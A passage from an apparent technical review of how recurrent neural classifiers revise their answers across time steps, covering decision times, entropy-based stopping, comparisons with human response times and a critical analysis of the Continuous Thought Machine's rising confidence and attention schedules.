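Here c̃(t) is the newly computed content and ∘ means multiplication unit by unit. The gates f and i, whose values lie between 0 and 1, set how much of the old memory to keep and how much new content to add. The loss weights every step equally. Zamir and colleagues argue that a network trained with this loss cannot use its first step only to detect edges, as the early layers of a feedforward network do, because that step must already produce a full classification. In their account, the network predicts the broad category first and refines it later.

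An experiment tested the effect of the loss on a network that applies its 12 layers four times. The table gives the network's accuracy on the 100 classes.

| Step | Loss at every step | Loss at the last step only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | 36.2% |
| 2 | 70.6% | 62.1% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 68.0% |
| 4 | 71.1% | 71.3% |

Both versions finish almost level, but the per-step loss nearly doubles the accuracy of the first answer. To examine the broad categories, the researchers added up the probabilities of the classes in each group,

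P(group k) = Σ p(i), summed over the classes i in group k

and took the group with the largest sum as the broad answer. They then measured how often the broad answer was right among images whose narrow answer was wrong. Although training used no group labels, the recurrent network scored well on this measure from its earliest outputs. Feedforward networks reached the same level only at their last layer, even with a separately trained output layer at each depth.

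Summing the class probabilities within each broad category makes the broad answer depend on how spread out the probabilities are. Suppose an image shows a dog, and the network gives truck a score of 2, dog, cat and fox 1.5 each, and bus and car 0. Truck has the highest probability, 0.32, but the three animals together have 0.59, so the broad answer is animal. If all the scores triple, the ranking of the classes stays the same, but the animals' total falls to 0.40 and the broad answer becomes vehicle. A network whose scores only grow from step to step could therefore do better on this measure early in a run than late, without any coarse-to-fine strategy.

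Spread-out probabilities identify the right group only if they favour it, since a completely even spread would give every group 5%. Networks without a loop also favour the right group. In one comparison on CIFAR-100, Zamir and colleagues' recurrent network named the right class for 68.2% of images and the right group for 79.7%. Images with the right class can account for at most 68.2 of those 79.7 points, so the group was right for at least 36% of the images with a wrong class. The same calculation gives 36% for a feedforward residual network. A wrong class picked at random would belong to the right group only 4% of the time. Any good classifier tends to confuse similar classes because they share visual features.

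The 12-layer network also identifies the exact class of 67.9% of the images at its first step, so its predictions can move from a broad category to a narrow one for at most the remaining 32.1%.

A stricter test would use the group containing the top class as the broad answer, because rescaling the scores cannot change it. Any group settles no later than the top class, because it cannot change once the class stops changing. The test would therefore also need random groups of five classes for comparison. To support coarse-to-fine processing, the real groups would have to settle earlier than the random ones. The summed probabilities show that early wrong answers carry information about the broad category, but they don't show whether the network determines the category before the class.

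### Class regions in the state space

Whether the next step changes the answer depends on how far the state is from the border of its class region and how far it moves. Thorat and colleagues examined both in networks that sort pictures into 100 classes over 10 steps. The state that enters the readout has 512 numbers. Because the readout has no bias, the score of class i is

s(i) = wᵢ · h = ‖wᵢ‖ ‖h‖ cos θᵢ

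where wᵢ is the row of the readout matrix for class i, ‖h‖ is the length (norm) of the state, and θᵢ is the angle between the two. Since lengthening the state does not change the top class, the region of states that the readout assigns to one class is a cone with its tip at the origin, which Thorat and colleagues call a readout zone.

The border between classes i and j consists of the states that give them equal scores, so (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h = 0. The distance of a state from that border is

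d = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

For a fixed direction, the state's distance d from the border is proportional to its length. All the cones meet at the origin, so a short state is close to every border. A long state can be close to a border if it points almost as much towards another class as towards its own. With two classes whose rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the border is the diagonal, and a state at angle θ from the row of class A has d = ‖h‖ sin(45° − θ).

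| Length of state | Angle from A's row | Distance from the border |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15° | 2.00 |
| 1 | 15° | 0.50 |
| 4 | 40° | 0.35 |

All three states belong to class A. A step of length 1 could move the second or third state into class B, but not the first.

In the trained network, all 100 rows lay inside their own cones, so the angle to a row is a reasonable guide to how central a state is. Adding a bias made little difference. Its length was 0.27, while the states' lengths ranged from 5.1 to 17.9.

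### Movement before and after the right answer

Thorat and colleagues found that a network's states kept changing after it had found the right class. They studied images that the network classified correctly from some step until the end of the run. At each step, the states had moved about as far for images that were already classified correctly as for images that were still wrong. All the states moved less as the run went on, and the changes kept shrinking when the researchers extended the run to 80 steps. The same slowing occurred in networks with random weights, which cannot classify anything. A trace that flattens out is therefore poor evidence that the network has finished classifying.

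If all states move about equally far, those that change class should start nearer a border, and the measurements fit this. At a given step, the states of images that were still misclassified were shorter than those of correctly classified images and pointed less directly along the row of their current class. This held for connections within a layer and from higher layers to lower ones, and for feedback added to the network's other signals or multiplied with them.

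Length and angle are only indirect measures of the distance d. The readout has 100 rows in a space of 512 dimensions, so at least 412 dimensions have no effect on any score. Activity in those dimensions makes the state longer and lowers its cosine with every row without moving it towards or away from a border. Computing d itself would avoid this problem.

The difference in length arises even without the loop. Thorat and colleagues passed the same images through two feedforward networks trained on the same dataset and found that the lengths of their states predicted how soon the recurrent network would settle on the correct class for each image. The lengths in an untrained feedforward network did not predict this. According to the figure's caption, longer states went with earlier correct classification, which agrees with the main result, although one sentence in the appendix gives the opposite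 relationship. Thorat and colleagues suggest that atypical images match the trained features poorly and so produce weak activity from the start.

The wrong states also leaned towards the correct class. Classes differ in how similar they are to the one the network currently predicts, so the researchers compared states within the same cone. A wrong state had a higher cosine with the row of its correct class than with the rows of the other wrong states' correct classes. A probe could have found this information before the answer changed.

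These analyses included only images that the network ended up classifying correctly and stably. Its highest accuracy on test images was 53%, so nearly half of them were left out. This selection also makes the lean that the researchers found more likely to appear, because a state that reaches the right cone in a few short steps probably started fairly near it. Images that stay wrong might also have short states, or might lean towards several wrong classes. Testing whether a short state and a lean predict a correction would require measuring both in all the images that are wrong at an early step, then checking which ones the network corrects.

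### When the last change comes

The decision time records when the answer changed for the last time, and its distribution over many inputs reveals things that average accuracy conceals. Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating velocity fields with planted point attractors via Neural-ODEs for classification purposes*, measured it in a type of network that computes a velocity v for its state. A computer follows this velocity in small steps of size Δ:

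h(t+Δ) = h(t) + Δ v(h(t))

The function v stays the same throughout, so each step is a recurrent update. The network uses the input only as its starting state. Each class has a target point, and the predicted class at any moment is the one whose target is nearest.

The simplest task uses two interleaved spirals of points in a plane, one for each class, with targets at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). After 40 steps, the network classified 92.2% of the test points correctly. The label never changed for 37% of the training points and 36% of the test points. If these points are given a decision time of zero, the median decision time was step 3 on the training set and step 4 on the test set, roughly a tenth of the run. Only about 5% of the points changed label in the last quarter of the run, and 0.5% of the test points changed at the last step.

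The 37% are points that began on the side of the plane where they would end, and the network had not necessarily recognised them at once. At the start, the nearer target depends only on whether a point lies in the left or right half of the plane, and accuracy at that stage was at chance. An early decision time also does not imply a correct answer, because the network can settle on a wrong label too.

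Some points started with the right label, lost it and regained it. Pacifico and colleagues found that 8.4% of test points switched between right and wrong at least twice. The figure was 39.9% when each spiral wound round twice instead of once. The researchers attribute the increase to the more entangled data, but they also doubled the number of hidden units and steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of entanglement.

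In a toy problem like this, one can see the whole computation by drawing the velocity at every point of the plane and tracing how each label arises. The problem also proves that average accuracy can rise smoothly while individual answers switch back and forth. We can't infer from it how often image classifiers do this, because paths in a plane cannot cross, so a point may have to travel around the other class to reach its target, while a state with hundreds of dimensions has more routes available. The median of a tenth of the run also depends partly on the run length chosen. If the researchers ran the same network for twice as long and no labels changed in the extra time, the median would fall to a twentieth.

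Pacifico and colleagues repeated the measurements on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes, with 80 steps and an accuracy of 89.3%. The median decision time was about a twelfth of the run, close to the result for the spirals. But only about 13% of the pictures kept their first label throughout, and chance could explain most of these, since the first label is nearly random and would match the final one about a tenth of the time. Only 3.5% switched between right and wrong at least twice. Most of these ended up wrong, and they were mainly garments that are easy to confuse, such as shirts and pullovers. Their states were almost equally far from two targets when they switched, whereas such points on the spirals had gone deep into the wrong class's region before returning.

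Stopping at step 43 lowered the accuracy only from 89.3% to 89.2%, although 2.3% of the predicted labels still changed after that. These later changes corrected only slightly more errors than they introduced.

### Stopping at an entropy threshold

The decision time is known only after the run, so it cannot be used to determine when the network should stop. Entropy can be computed at every step, and Spoerer and colleagues' network stops once the entropy of its averaged output falls below a threshold. A lower threshold requires more confidence, so the network runs longer. At one threshold they examined in detail, the network stopped early on about half the images and was highly accurate on them.

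The researchers set the threshold after training, so the same network can be adjusted for speed or accuracy as needed. It may be slightly less accurate than a feedforward network at the first step. On ImageNet, with the threshold set so that the two used about the same amount of computation, it reached 57.7% accuracy, against 58.4% for the feedforward network. When run for more steps, it reached 64.4%.

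If the readout has no bias, an entropy threshold is partly a threshold on the length of the state vector, because a longer vector in the same direction gives lower entropy. Images that produce weak activity on the first pass therefore tend to take longer to reach the threshold. Thorat and colleagues found that feedforward networks produce shorter state vectors for the images that the recurrent network is slow to get right. Slow responses to hard images can therefore start from a difference in activity that exists before any feedback has acted.

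Researchers have also tried to reproduce how people benefit from looking longer. *Emergent mechanisms of evidence integration in recurrent neural networks* (2018) described recurrent networks that gained nothing from extra steps when the noise in an image stayed the same, although people take longer over such images. It suggested that the networks lacked internal noise that extra time could average out. *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025) presents a model that classifies handwritten digits and stops when entropy falls below a threshold. Its response time to the same image varies between runs. Lower thresholds gave slower and more accurate answers, and a digit that looked like both a 4 and a 7 produced long and widely varying response times. These are well-known features of human decisions, but reproducing them is a weaker test than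 predicting how long people take over each picture.

### Comparing the steps with human response times

Spoerer and colleagues compared their network's stopping times with human response times. They fitted new readouts that separated animate from inanimate objects, then chose the stopping threshold that gave the highest correlation between the network's times and the human ones. To keep the test fair, they set the threshold with one group of people and pictures and tested it on others. The feedforward networks also had readouts at several depths, so they could respond early or late as well.

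One of these controls, the unrolled network with separate weights for every step, classified images better than the recurrent network but predicted human reaction times less well. Spoerer and colleagues conclude that reusing the same connections may matter for explaining these times. However, no feedforward network predicted the times significantly better than another control, a recurrent network with random weights, and some did significantly worse. Training improved the recurrent network's predictions, but part of its advantage over the feedforward networks seems to come from the architecture and the fitted readouts.

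Goetschalckx and colleagues applied the loss only at the end of a 40-step run (80 steps for one task). Their network's outputs represent the amount of evidence for each class, and its uncertainty is high when the total evidence is low. The predicted reaction time is the area under the curve of uncertainty over time. Because the loss does not fit the output layer to the network's early states, some of the early uncertainty may come from the output layer rather than from the states themselves.

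In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte, 2026), a recurrent network learns how much to rely on each of its five time steps. It assigns a weight to each step for each image, and its answer is the weighted average of the five sets of class probabilities. The loss penalizes weight on later steps. The predicted time is the average step number under these weights. It measures how much the network relies on later steps, not when it stops, because the network always runs all five. The network relied more on later steps when the researchers covered part of an image, which they had never done in training.

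Such comparisons can also be made with networks that have no loop. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) uses VGGT, a vision transformer, and takes the layer at which the model has solved a trial as the predicted time.

| Source | Human task | Correlation with human times |
|---|---|---|
| Goetschalckx and colleagues | Are two dots on the same object? | 0.31 |
| Goetschalckx and colleagues | Which basket will a falling ball land in? | 0.31 |
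| Goetschalckx and colleagues | Is a scene natural or man-made? | 0.19 |
| Butkus and colleagues | Which of ten classes does a photograph show? | 0.30, or 0.26 after controlling for difficulty |
| *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* | Judging three-dimensional shape | 0.80 across group averages; 0.16 after controlling for confidence |

A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 10% of the variation in human times. Some of the rest is noise that no model could predict, so the figure understates the match by an unknown amount. The transformer's 0.80 is not comparable with the other figures. Judging by its statistics, the researchers calculated it over 19 averages, and averaging removes most of the variation between trials.

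In *SATBench*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2022) fixed the response time and measured accuracy instead. People who answer whenever they like take longer on harder pictures, which mixes up the effects of time and difficulty. The 148 participants sorted photographs into 16 categories and had to answer at a beep, which came at one of five times between 500 and 1,500 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Accuracy rose gradually with the time allowed, from near chance to about 75%. The researchers matched the five beep times to five successive outputs of each network.

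The recurrent network, whose design came from Spoerer and colleagues, was among the worst at reproducing the human curves. The best were two versions of a cascaded network, a feedforward design whose training pulls each output towards later ones. In one version, all the layers work in parallel and pass on partial results, while the other reads the output after successive blocks of layers. These were the only networks whose correlation with people across object categories exceeded 0.5. Human accuracy rose at almost the same rate however much noise or blur the researchers added, and none of the networks reproduced this. A recurrent design can thus predict which pictures take people longer and still poorly predict how their accuracy grows with time.

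### From a match in timing to a match in process

Two systems can take longer over the same pictures simply because those pictures are hard. The 2026 results controlled for difficulty and confidence, and some correlation remained, which reduces this concern. But some correlation also remained for VGGT, which has no loop, so a correlation beyond shared difficulty is not a sign of recurrence. The shape of the human curve doesn't identify the process either. *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks*, the later journal version of the beep experiment, notes that drift-diffusion models capture this shape accurately. In these models, a quantity wanders at random until it reaches a boundary, and they cannot take an image as input.

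People and networks also differ in which pictures are hard for them. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, attribute this difference to early processing rather than to later processes such as feedback and memory in the human observers. If they are right, making a network's recurrence more human-like would not remove the difference.

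Evidence about process is stronger when a proposed mechanism predicts a specific pattern of times. In the task with two dots, people seem to spread their attention gradually along an object. Goetschalckx and colleagues saw similar spreading in their network's states, where activity started at the dots and filled the object. The network's times correlated more strongly with a distance measure that accounts for the object's shape (0.80) than with the straight-line distance between the dots (0.45). The times were also longer when the dots lay in a narrow part of the object. General difficulty would not obviously produce these effects.

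*How the visual brain can learn to parse images* goes further by comparing versions of one mechanism, which is more informative than a single correlation. In its network, activity also spreads from a starting point, but at several spatial scales at once, so it fills wide regions faster than narrow ones. Versions with more scales fit human reaction times better, including the data that Goetschalckx and colleagues had used.

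On mazes, the time predicted by Goetschalckx and colleagues' network rose with the length of the path between two marked places (correlation 0.84). People also take longer over longer paths. Junctions along the path slow people down too, but the researchers found no evidence that they affected the network. They suggest that the network may explore any number of branches at once.

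## Why confidence can rise without new evidence: the Continuous Thought Machine

The Continuous Thought Machine (CTM) classifies a photograph in 50 steps. Its confidence usually rises along the way, while its attention moves across the picture. Its developers work mainly at the company Sakana AI. The company's *Introducing Continuous Thought Machines* calls the attention patterns "a window into the model's reasoning process". The developers also released the trained network. In an analysis of it published in October 2026, Hannagan attributes most of the rise in confidence to growth in the size of the scores.

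### From frozen image features to class scores

Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025) describe the design in a technical report. The image network supplies frozen features as a 14 by 14 grid of vectors, k₁ to k₁₉₆. The recurrent part has 4,096 units, which the papers call neurons.

At each step, the network computes a query, q, which determines which features it takes in. In simplified form, location l gets the attention weight

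α(l) = exp(q · k_l / √d) / Σₘ exp(q · k_m / √d)

where d is the number of entries in each vector. A location gets more weight when its features match the query. The weighted sum of the features, o = Σ α(l) k_l, is all the information about the picture that enters the recurrent part at that step.

A layer that connects all the neurons then combines o with the current state, h(t), and produces a new input a_i(t) for each neuron i. Each neuron has a small network of its own, g_i, which turns its last M inputs into its next activation:

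a(t) = f(o(t), h(t))

h_i(t+1) = g_i(a_i(t−M+1), …, a_i(t))

The output layer does not read this state. It reads a running record of which neurons are active together, which the papers call synchronization. For neurons i and j, the entry in the record is

S_ij(t) = [h_i(1) h_j(1) + … + h_i(t) h_j(t)] / √t

Two activations with the same sign raise the entry, and two with opposite signs lower it. The class scores are weighted sums of 8,196 such entries, s(t) = W S(t), and the next query is computed the same way from another 2,048. The full formula can give older steps less weight, but Darlow and colleagues report that training on ImageNet did this meaningfully for only 3 of the 8,196 pairs.

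Darlow and colleagues first tried to read the output directly from the state, but the neurons' activity oscillated too much for stable results. SensorimotorAI's *Continuous Thought Machines and how to think about thought* (2026), a summary of a talk by Darlow, explains that the state's geometry changes too fast for a fixed output layer. The rotating code has the same problem. Adding up products over all the steps so far gives the output layer an input that changes more slowly.

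The starting state is the same for every picture, so the network can learn about a particular picture only through attention.

### A loss on two chosen steps

The CTM produces class probabilities at every step, but its loss uses at most two of them. Besides the cross-entropy L(t), each step has a certainty

C(t) = 1 − H(t) / log K

where H(t) is the entropy and K the number of classes, so certainty rises from 0 to 1 as entropy falls from its maximum to zero. For each training image, the loss averages the cross-entropy at the step where it is lowest, t₁, and at the step with the highest certainty, t₂:

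L = [L(t₁) + L(t₂)] / 2

Two invented runs on a two-class problem illustrate what this rewards. The columns for the steps give the probability of the correct class.

| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | CTM loss | Average loss over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure and wrong at step 2 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Sure and wrong at step 2 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.98 | 1.20 |

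In the upper run, the wrong answer at step 2 adds nothing to the loss, because step 4 has both the lowest loss and the highest certainty. In the lower run, step 2 is the most certain step, so its wrong answer accounts for most of the loss. Training therefore does not penalize wrong answers along the way as long as they are uncertain. According to SensorimotorAI, Darlow calls this "freedom of thought".

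The loss also favours rising certainty. It depends only on the chosen steps, where training raises the probability of the correct class and so usually lowers the entropy. Because every run begins in the same state, the earliest outputs contain little information about the image and cannot be both certain and correct for most images. Certainty therefore has to rise between the start and the chosen steps, but the loss does not require it to keep rising until the end. When Darlow and colleagues trained CTMs on CIFAR-100, the most certain steps formed one early group and one late group, whatever the length of the run.

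A network can exploit the freedom at the other steps. In his talk, Darlow warned that CTMs trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 can "cheat" by assigning classes to particular steps. For instance, a network could output "cat" at step 3 and "dog" at step 4 for every picture. Some step would always have a low loss, and the network would only need to make that step the most certain. The network would appear to consider each class in turn, but the sequence would never change. With 1,000 classes and 50 steps, it cannot give each class its own step.

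### The developers' reading of the traces

On ImageNet, the CTM's most probable class was correct for 72.5% of images (top-1 accuracy), and the correct class was among its five most probable for 89.9%. Darlow and colleagues concentrated on how the outputs develop over the 50 steps rather than on achieving record accuracy.

Most images passed a certainty of 0.8 in fewer than ten steps, but others took much longer and roughly a fifth never did. The developers suggest stopping at such a threshold to save computation, as Spoerer and colleagues did with entropy. With 1,000 classes, an even split among four of them gives a certainty of 0.8, even though each of the four has a probability of only 0.25.

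Up to about step 15, the latest output was a good choice of answer. After that, the most certain output so far was more accurate than the latest one. Averaging the scores over all steps was the least accurate method. The researchers infer that the network improves its prediction and may pass through wrong answers of low certainty, and they show an image where this happens. The accuracy figures support the claim that predictions improve. The low certainty of the wrong answers is weaker evidence for a reasoning process, because the loss penalises confident errors and leaves out many uncertain ones.

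Darlow and colleagues also found that the CTM was well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities matched how often it was right. But they measured calibration using the chosen class's probability averaged over all the steps so far. If that probability goes from 0.3 to 0.6, 0.9 and then 0.96, the average is 0.69, much lower than the latest value of 0.96.

The confidence of a single late output appears less well calibrated. For any set of class probabilities, the highest is at least 1 − H/2, where H is the entropy in bits. Hannagan measured an average entropy of 0.46 bits at the last step, and an image's entropy at its most certain step cannot be higher than at its last. The average top probability at the most certain step must therefore be at least 0.77. Accuracy at that step was 72.3% (95% interval: 69.5% to 75.0%), so the network was overconfident by at least about five percentage points.

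The developers' most striking evidence is their heat maps of the network's attention. In Sakana AI's example of a gorilla, attention moves from the eyes to the nose and then the mouth. *Continuous Thought Machines*, the conference version of the work, adds that attention moves around the image more as training proceeds, with some evidence of shifts between broad and narrow views. Nobody trained the network to move its attention this way. These descriptions come from inspecting individual images, and that cannot establish whether the path of attention depends on the image or affects the answer.

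### Class information after one step

Hannagan ran the released network without further training. For most tests, he used 1,000 validation images, one from each class. To find when the class becomes decodable, he took 50 images from each of 50 classes and fitted linear probes at 15 of the steps. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.02.

| What the readout uses | Accuracy after step 1 | Later accuracy |
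|---|---|---|
| Average of the fixed image features | 0.75 | unchanged |
| State | 0.79 | about 0.86 by steps 4 to 6 |
| Record of joint activity | 0.79 | about 0.87 by step 10 |
| Fixed point of the current update | 0.82 | about 0.86 by steps 4 to 6 |
| The network's own output layer, limited to the 50 classes | 0.73 | about 0.92 from step 13 |

Probes using only the features score 0.75, so the image network has mostly separated the classes before the first recurrent step. The features may contain more information about the class than this score reflects, because averaging them discards their positions and the probes had only about 40 training images per class.

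Hannagan found the fixed point by holding the features, the record and each neuron's input history constant and repeating the update until the state stopped changing. He tried 3,456 other starting states, and every run reached the same point as the run from the network's own state. In a normal run, the network doesn't reach the fixed point because the record changes at each step and moves it. The state ends up close to where the fixed point was one step earlier. The probes show the same lag, with accuracy on the state roughly matching accuracy on the fixed point one step before.

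The state therefore never comes to rest. Its movements grow during the run, while those of Thorat and colleagues' networks shrank. Most of the movement is common to all images, and differences between classes account for only about a tenth of the variance in the fixed points. The direction of those differences also changes. Its cosine with the final direction is near 0 at first, about 0.6 from step 6 to step 16, and about 0.1 near step 25, before rising again. An output layer fitted to the final states would probably misclassify many of the earlier ones, which supports the developers' choice to read from a record instead.

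The record is also easier to read at some steps than at others. From step 1 to its later level, accuracy rises by 19 points with the network's own output layer but by only 8 with the probes on the record. This comparison is rough because the probes had small training sets, but part of the network's improvement may come from the record becoming easier for its output layer to read, rather than from better information about the class.

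### Growing scores

Average entropy, as a share of its maximum, fell from 0.52 at the first step to 0.05 at the last, with most of the drop in the first ten steps. The initial value corresponds to an even split among about 35 classes, and the final one to a split among fewer than two. Hannagan separated the effects of updating the record and moving the state over the steps up to the most certain one. Updating the record lowered entropy by 0.43 on this scale, while moving the state raised it by 0.11.

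The formula for the record suggests how confidence can rise without new evidence. It adds up products over t steps but divides only by √t, so a constant contribution at every step makes the scores grow in proportion to √t. For example, if each step contributes 0.5 to the score of class A and nothing to class B, A's lead over B grows in proportion to √t.

| Step | Scores when dividing by √t | Probability of A | Scores when dividing by t | Probability of A |
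|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.62 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 1 and 0 | 0.73 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 2 and 0 | 0.88 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.62 |
| 36 | 3 and 0 | 0.95 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.62 |

Between steps 4 and 36, the scores triple and the probability of A rises from 0.73 to 0.95, even though no step after the first supplies new evidence.

Darlow and colleagues include the square root in both their equation and their code. Hannagan writes the record as a plain average, which would not grow in this way. If the released network follows the square-root formula, 50 identical contributions would make its scores about seven times as large as a single contribution would. The neurons' activity also changes during a run, so the square root may not account for all of the growth.

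To test whether size explains the fall in entropy, Hannagan rescaled the scores of 512 images to a common length c at every step:

s′(t) = c s(t) / ‖s(t)‖

In the example, with c = 3, the probability of A would be 0.95 from the first step on. In the real network, entropy stayed between 0.03 and 0.12 of its maximum, so the large fall disappeared. Hannagan concludes that the fall mostly reflects growing gain, like a volume setting being turned up, rather than accumulating evidence.

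Rescaling removes a rise in confidence only if the rise comes from the length of the score vector. If the scores changed from (2, 1.5) to (2.5, 0), the probability of A would rise from 0.62 to 0.92. Both vectors have length 2.5, so rescaling them to that length would leave the rise in place. But a large common length can make such a change hard to see. With c = 25, the two probabilities become 0.993 and 1.000. The range of 0.03 to 0.12 therefore does not prove that the relative scores stayed the same.

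The outputs cannot have changed by rescaling alone, because rescaling never changes the top class and the network's top class did change. It differed from the final one for 38% of images at step 4, 18% at step 8, 12% at step 16 and 8% at step 40. At least 8% of images therefore had a decision time after step 40, long after most of the fall in entropy.

Rising scores would be justified if each step brought independent evidence, just as ten people who each identify an animal from a different photograph give better grounds for confidence than one person does. Rereading the same features does not justify more confidence unless the later readings extract something the earlier ones missed. The CTM could do this by attending to different parts of the picture, so the rising scores alone are not enough to tell whether the added confidence is justified.

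### Repeating one state

In another test, Hannagan stopped the state from changing after step 4 but kept adding it to the record for the remaining 46 steps, so no further information about the picture could reach the output. Entropy still fell to 0.022 of its maximum by step 50, compared with 0.047 in the normal run. Confidence was therefore higher than normal, but accuracy at the last step was 0.28 instead of 0.73.

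Hannagan infers that the network computes its answer from the spread of states along the run, not from any single state. Stopping the state later, at step 10 or 20, did even more harm, although the record then contained more distinct states. Entropy stayed roughly level and accuracy fell to between 0.02 and 0.03. The probes on 50 classes still recovered the class from states around those steps more than 80% of the time. The output layer had been trained only on records of changing states, so accuracy probably collapsed at least in part because the record was unfamiliar.

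When Hannagan entered the normal states into the record in random order, the final accuracy stayed at 0.72, but the entropy at intermediate steps changed. The formula predicts the same final accuracy when old steps do not fade, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The network had already produced those states in their normal order, each from the one before, so the experiment does not show that order is irrelevant to the computation.

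The intermediate outputs can therefore change while the final answer stays the same. When the states are shuffled, the provisional answers depend on the arbitrary order in which the states enter.

### Attention on a shared schedule

The network might still be searching the picture as its confidence grows. Hannagan tested this by changing the queries and measuring accuracy at the step where the network was most certain about each image.

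| Query at each step | Accuracy | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| The image's own | 72.3% | none |
| Another image's query from the same step | 67.5% | −7% |
| The image's own first query, repeated | 48.0% | −34% |
| No query, with equal attention everywhere | 14.5% | −80% |

With no attention at all, the network labelled every image "football helmet", because nothing distinguished one run from another.

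Using another image's queries reduced the number of correct answers by a net 48 in 1,000, so the network relies little on queries tailored to the image. Repeating the first query lowered accuracy far more, so the progression of queries matters. Some of that drop may again be because the network wasn't trained under such conditions.

A query taken from another image still has to match features of the present picture, so it does not simply send attention to the same locations as before. If it matches features typical of eyes, it will pick out the eyes of whichever animal is there. A fixed sequence of queries could therefore move attention from the gorilla's eyes to its nose and mouth, and the heat map would look like a search planned for that picture.

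The attention maps support this account. When Hannagan replaced each image's query with the average query for that step, the resulting map had a cosine similarity of 0.936 with the true one. The small loss of accuracy is stronger evidence, because attention weights are never negative and so even unrelated maps would have some similarity. Adding the average change at that step to the current query also largely predicted the next query. The map from this predicted query had a similarity of 0.996 with the true one, compared with 0.948 if attention was assumed not to move.

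When the first query was repeated, the fixed point kept 97% of its motion, so the moving queries do not drive most of the movement in the state. The fixed point's path also produces the slow waves of activity across the neurons that the developers had noticed but assigned no function.

Two smaller CTMs show that confidence can rise without a useful sequence of queries. One classified handwritten digits with 95% accuracy, and the other classified CIFAR-10 pictures with 84% accuracy. Repeating the first query or swapping queries between images changed their accuracy by at most 0.3%, yet entropy still fell reliably in both. Early in the run, the state's own movement helped to lower entropy, which it did not do on ImageNet. Later, the record caused most of the fall.

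### What the later steps change

The recurrent steps improve the classification. The network changes its answer for more than a third of the images after step 4, and its own output layer becomes more accurate over about the first dozen steps. The claim that the CTM takes in an image through a series of different queries also holds, since repeating one query lowers accuracy by a third. The present evidence suggests that the series is much the same for every image, and that rising confidence is a poor measure of how much the network has learned from the image.

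These findings come from one trained network and a small sample of validation images. Another training run could produce a network that relies more on queries tailored to the image. Hannagan suggests that making the record's rate of forgetting depend on the input might allow this. Darlow and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to the analysis.

### Paths through mazes

Darlow and colleagues' best evidence for step-by-step work comes from mazes, which Hannagan did not examine. The network sees a picture of a maze and must output up to 100 moves from the start towards the goal. It has 75 steps and receives no explicit information about where each feature lies. In their examples, the network's attention moves along the route. When the route is longer than 100 moves and the network runs for twice as many steps, its attention continues along the rest of the path. For longer routes,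 they moved the starting point to the end of the predicted path and ran the network again. This worked almost perfectly on mazes of the training size and less well on larger ones.

*Continuous Thought Machines* also reports apparent changes of course in the traces, where attention sometimes starts down a wrong path and then switches to the right one. Early in training, attention often made a rough pass through the whole maze and then started again more slowly. Networks with too few steps to trace a long route developed other strategies, such as jumping a short way ahead and tracing that stretch backwards.

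Sakana AI stresses that nobody explicitly designed the network to trace paths. However, the training encouraged it to work from the start outwards, because at each stage the loss counted only the moves it already got right and the next five along the route. This could favour path-following without requiring it.

Swapping the queries would also be a useful test on mazes. Routes differ from maze to maze, so a schedule shared by all inputs could not follow each of them. If the network uses its attention to find the route, queries from another maze should reduce its accuracy by far more than the 7% that Hannagan found for photographs.

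## Traces when the input arrives piece by piece

A network that reads a sentence word by word gets new evidence at every step, which can justify a change in its provisional classification. But each update also transforms the existing state, so the state would change even without a new word. When the top class switches at a certain word, that word may have caused the switch, or the switch might have happened without it.

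### Separating the new input from the network's own dynamics

Let F(h, 0) be the state that follows h when the network receives a blank input. Any change of state then divides exactly into two parts:

h(t+1) − h(t) = [F(h(t), x(t+1)) − F(h(t), 0)] + [F(h(t), 0) − h(t)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new input, given the current state. The second is the change the network would have made without that input. With a linear readout, the change in each class score splits into the same two parts. Measuring them takes one extra update, since the next step has to be run twice from the same saved state, once with the real input and once with a blank. Continuing with blanks shows how much of the input's effect lasts.

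A small invented classifier of film reviews shows why this matters. Each word has a value v, and the state has a lasting part m and a fading part f:

m(t+1) = m(t) + v

f(t+1) = 0.5 f(t) + v

The score is m + f, and the network calls the review positive when the score is above zero.

| Step | Word | Value | Lasting part | Fading part | Score | Stop-now answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | awful | −3 | −3 | −3 | −6 | negative |
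| 2 | the | 0 | −3 | −1.5 | −4.5 | negative |
| 3 | great | 2 | −1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | positive |
| 4 | the | 0 | −1 | 0.625 | −0.375 | negative |

At step 3 the score rises by 4.75, with 4 coming from "great" and 0.75 from the fading of "awful". At step 4 the second "the" contributes nothing, and the switch back to negative comes entirely from the network's own dynamics. Someone who read only the trace would wrongly attribute the switch to that word.

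The control requires an input that is neutral for the network. A blank row in a picture of a digit is not neutral, because it means "no ink here", so the blank rows in Horoi and colleagues' experiment made digits look cut off. Holding the last input constant works for a video, where it freezes the picture, but not for a text, where it repeats the last word, and repeating a word like "awful" is not neutral.

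### Reading digits stroke by stroke

The plain method applies the output layer after every piece of input, with no such control. De Jong used it in *Incremental Sequence Learning* on the pen-stroke digits, including the 0 that the network classified as a 4 and then as a 6. Each digit is a sequence of pen movements, about 40 steps on average, with signals for the end of each stroke and the end of the digit. De Jong trained the network first to predict the next movement and then to classify the digit, and it reached 96.0% accuracy.

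The trace for a 3 passes through 7 and 2, then reaches 3 after 20 points. For a 9, the class 5 leads until the last few points arrive, and some ambiguity remains even then. De Jong suggests that this 9's open loop and straight top line may explain the 5.

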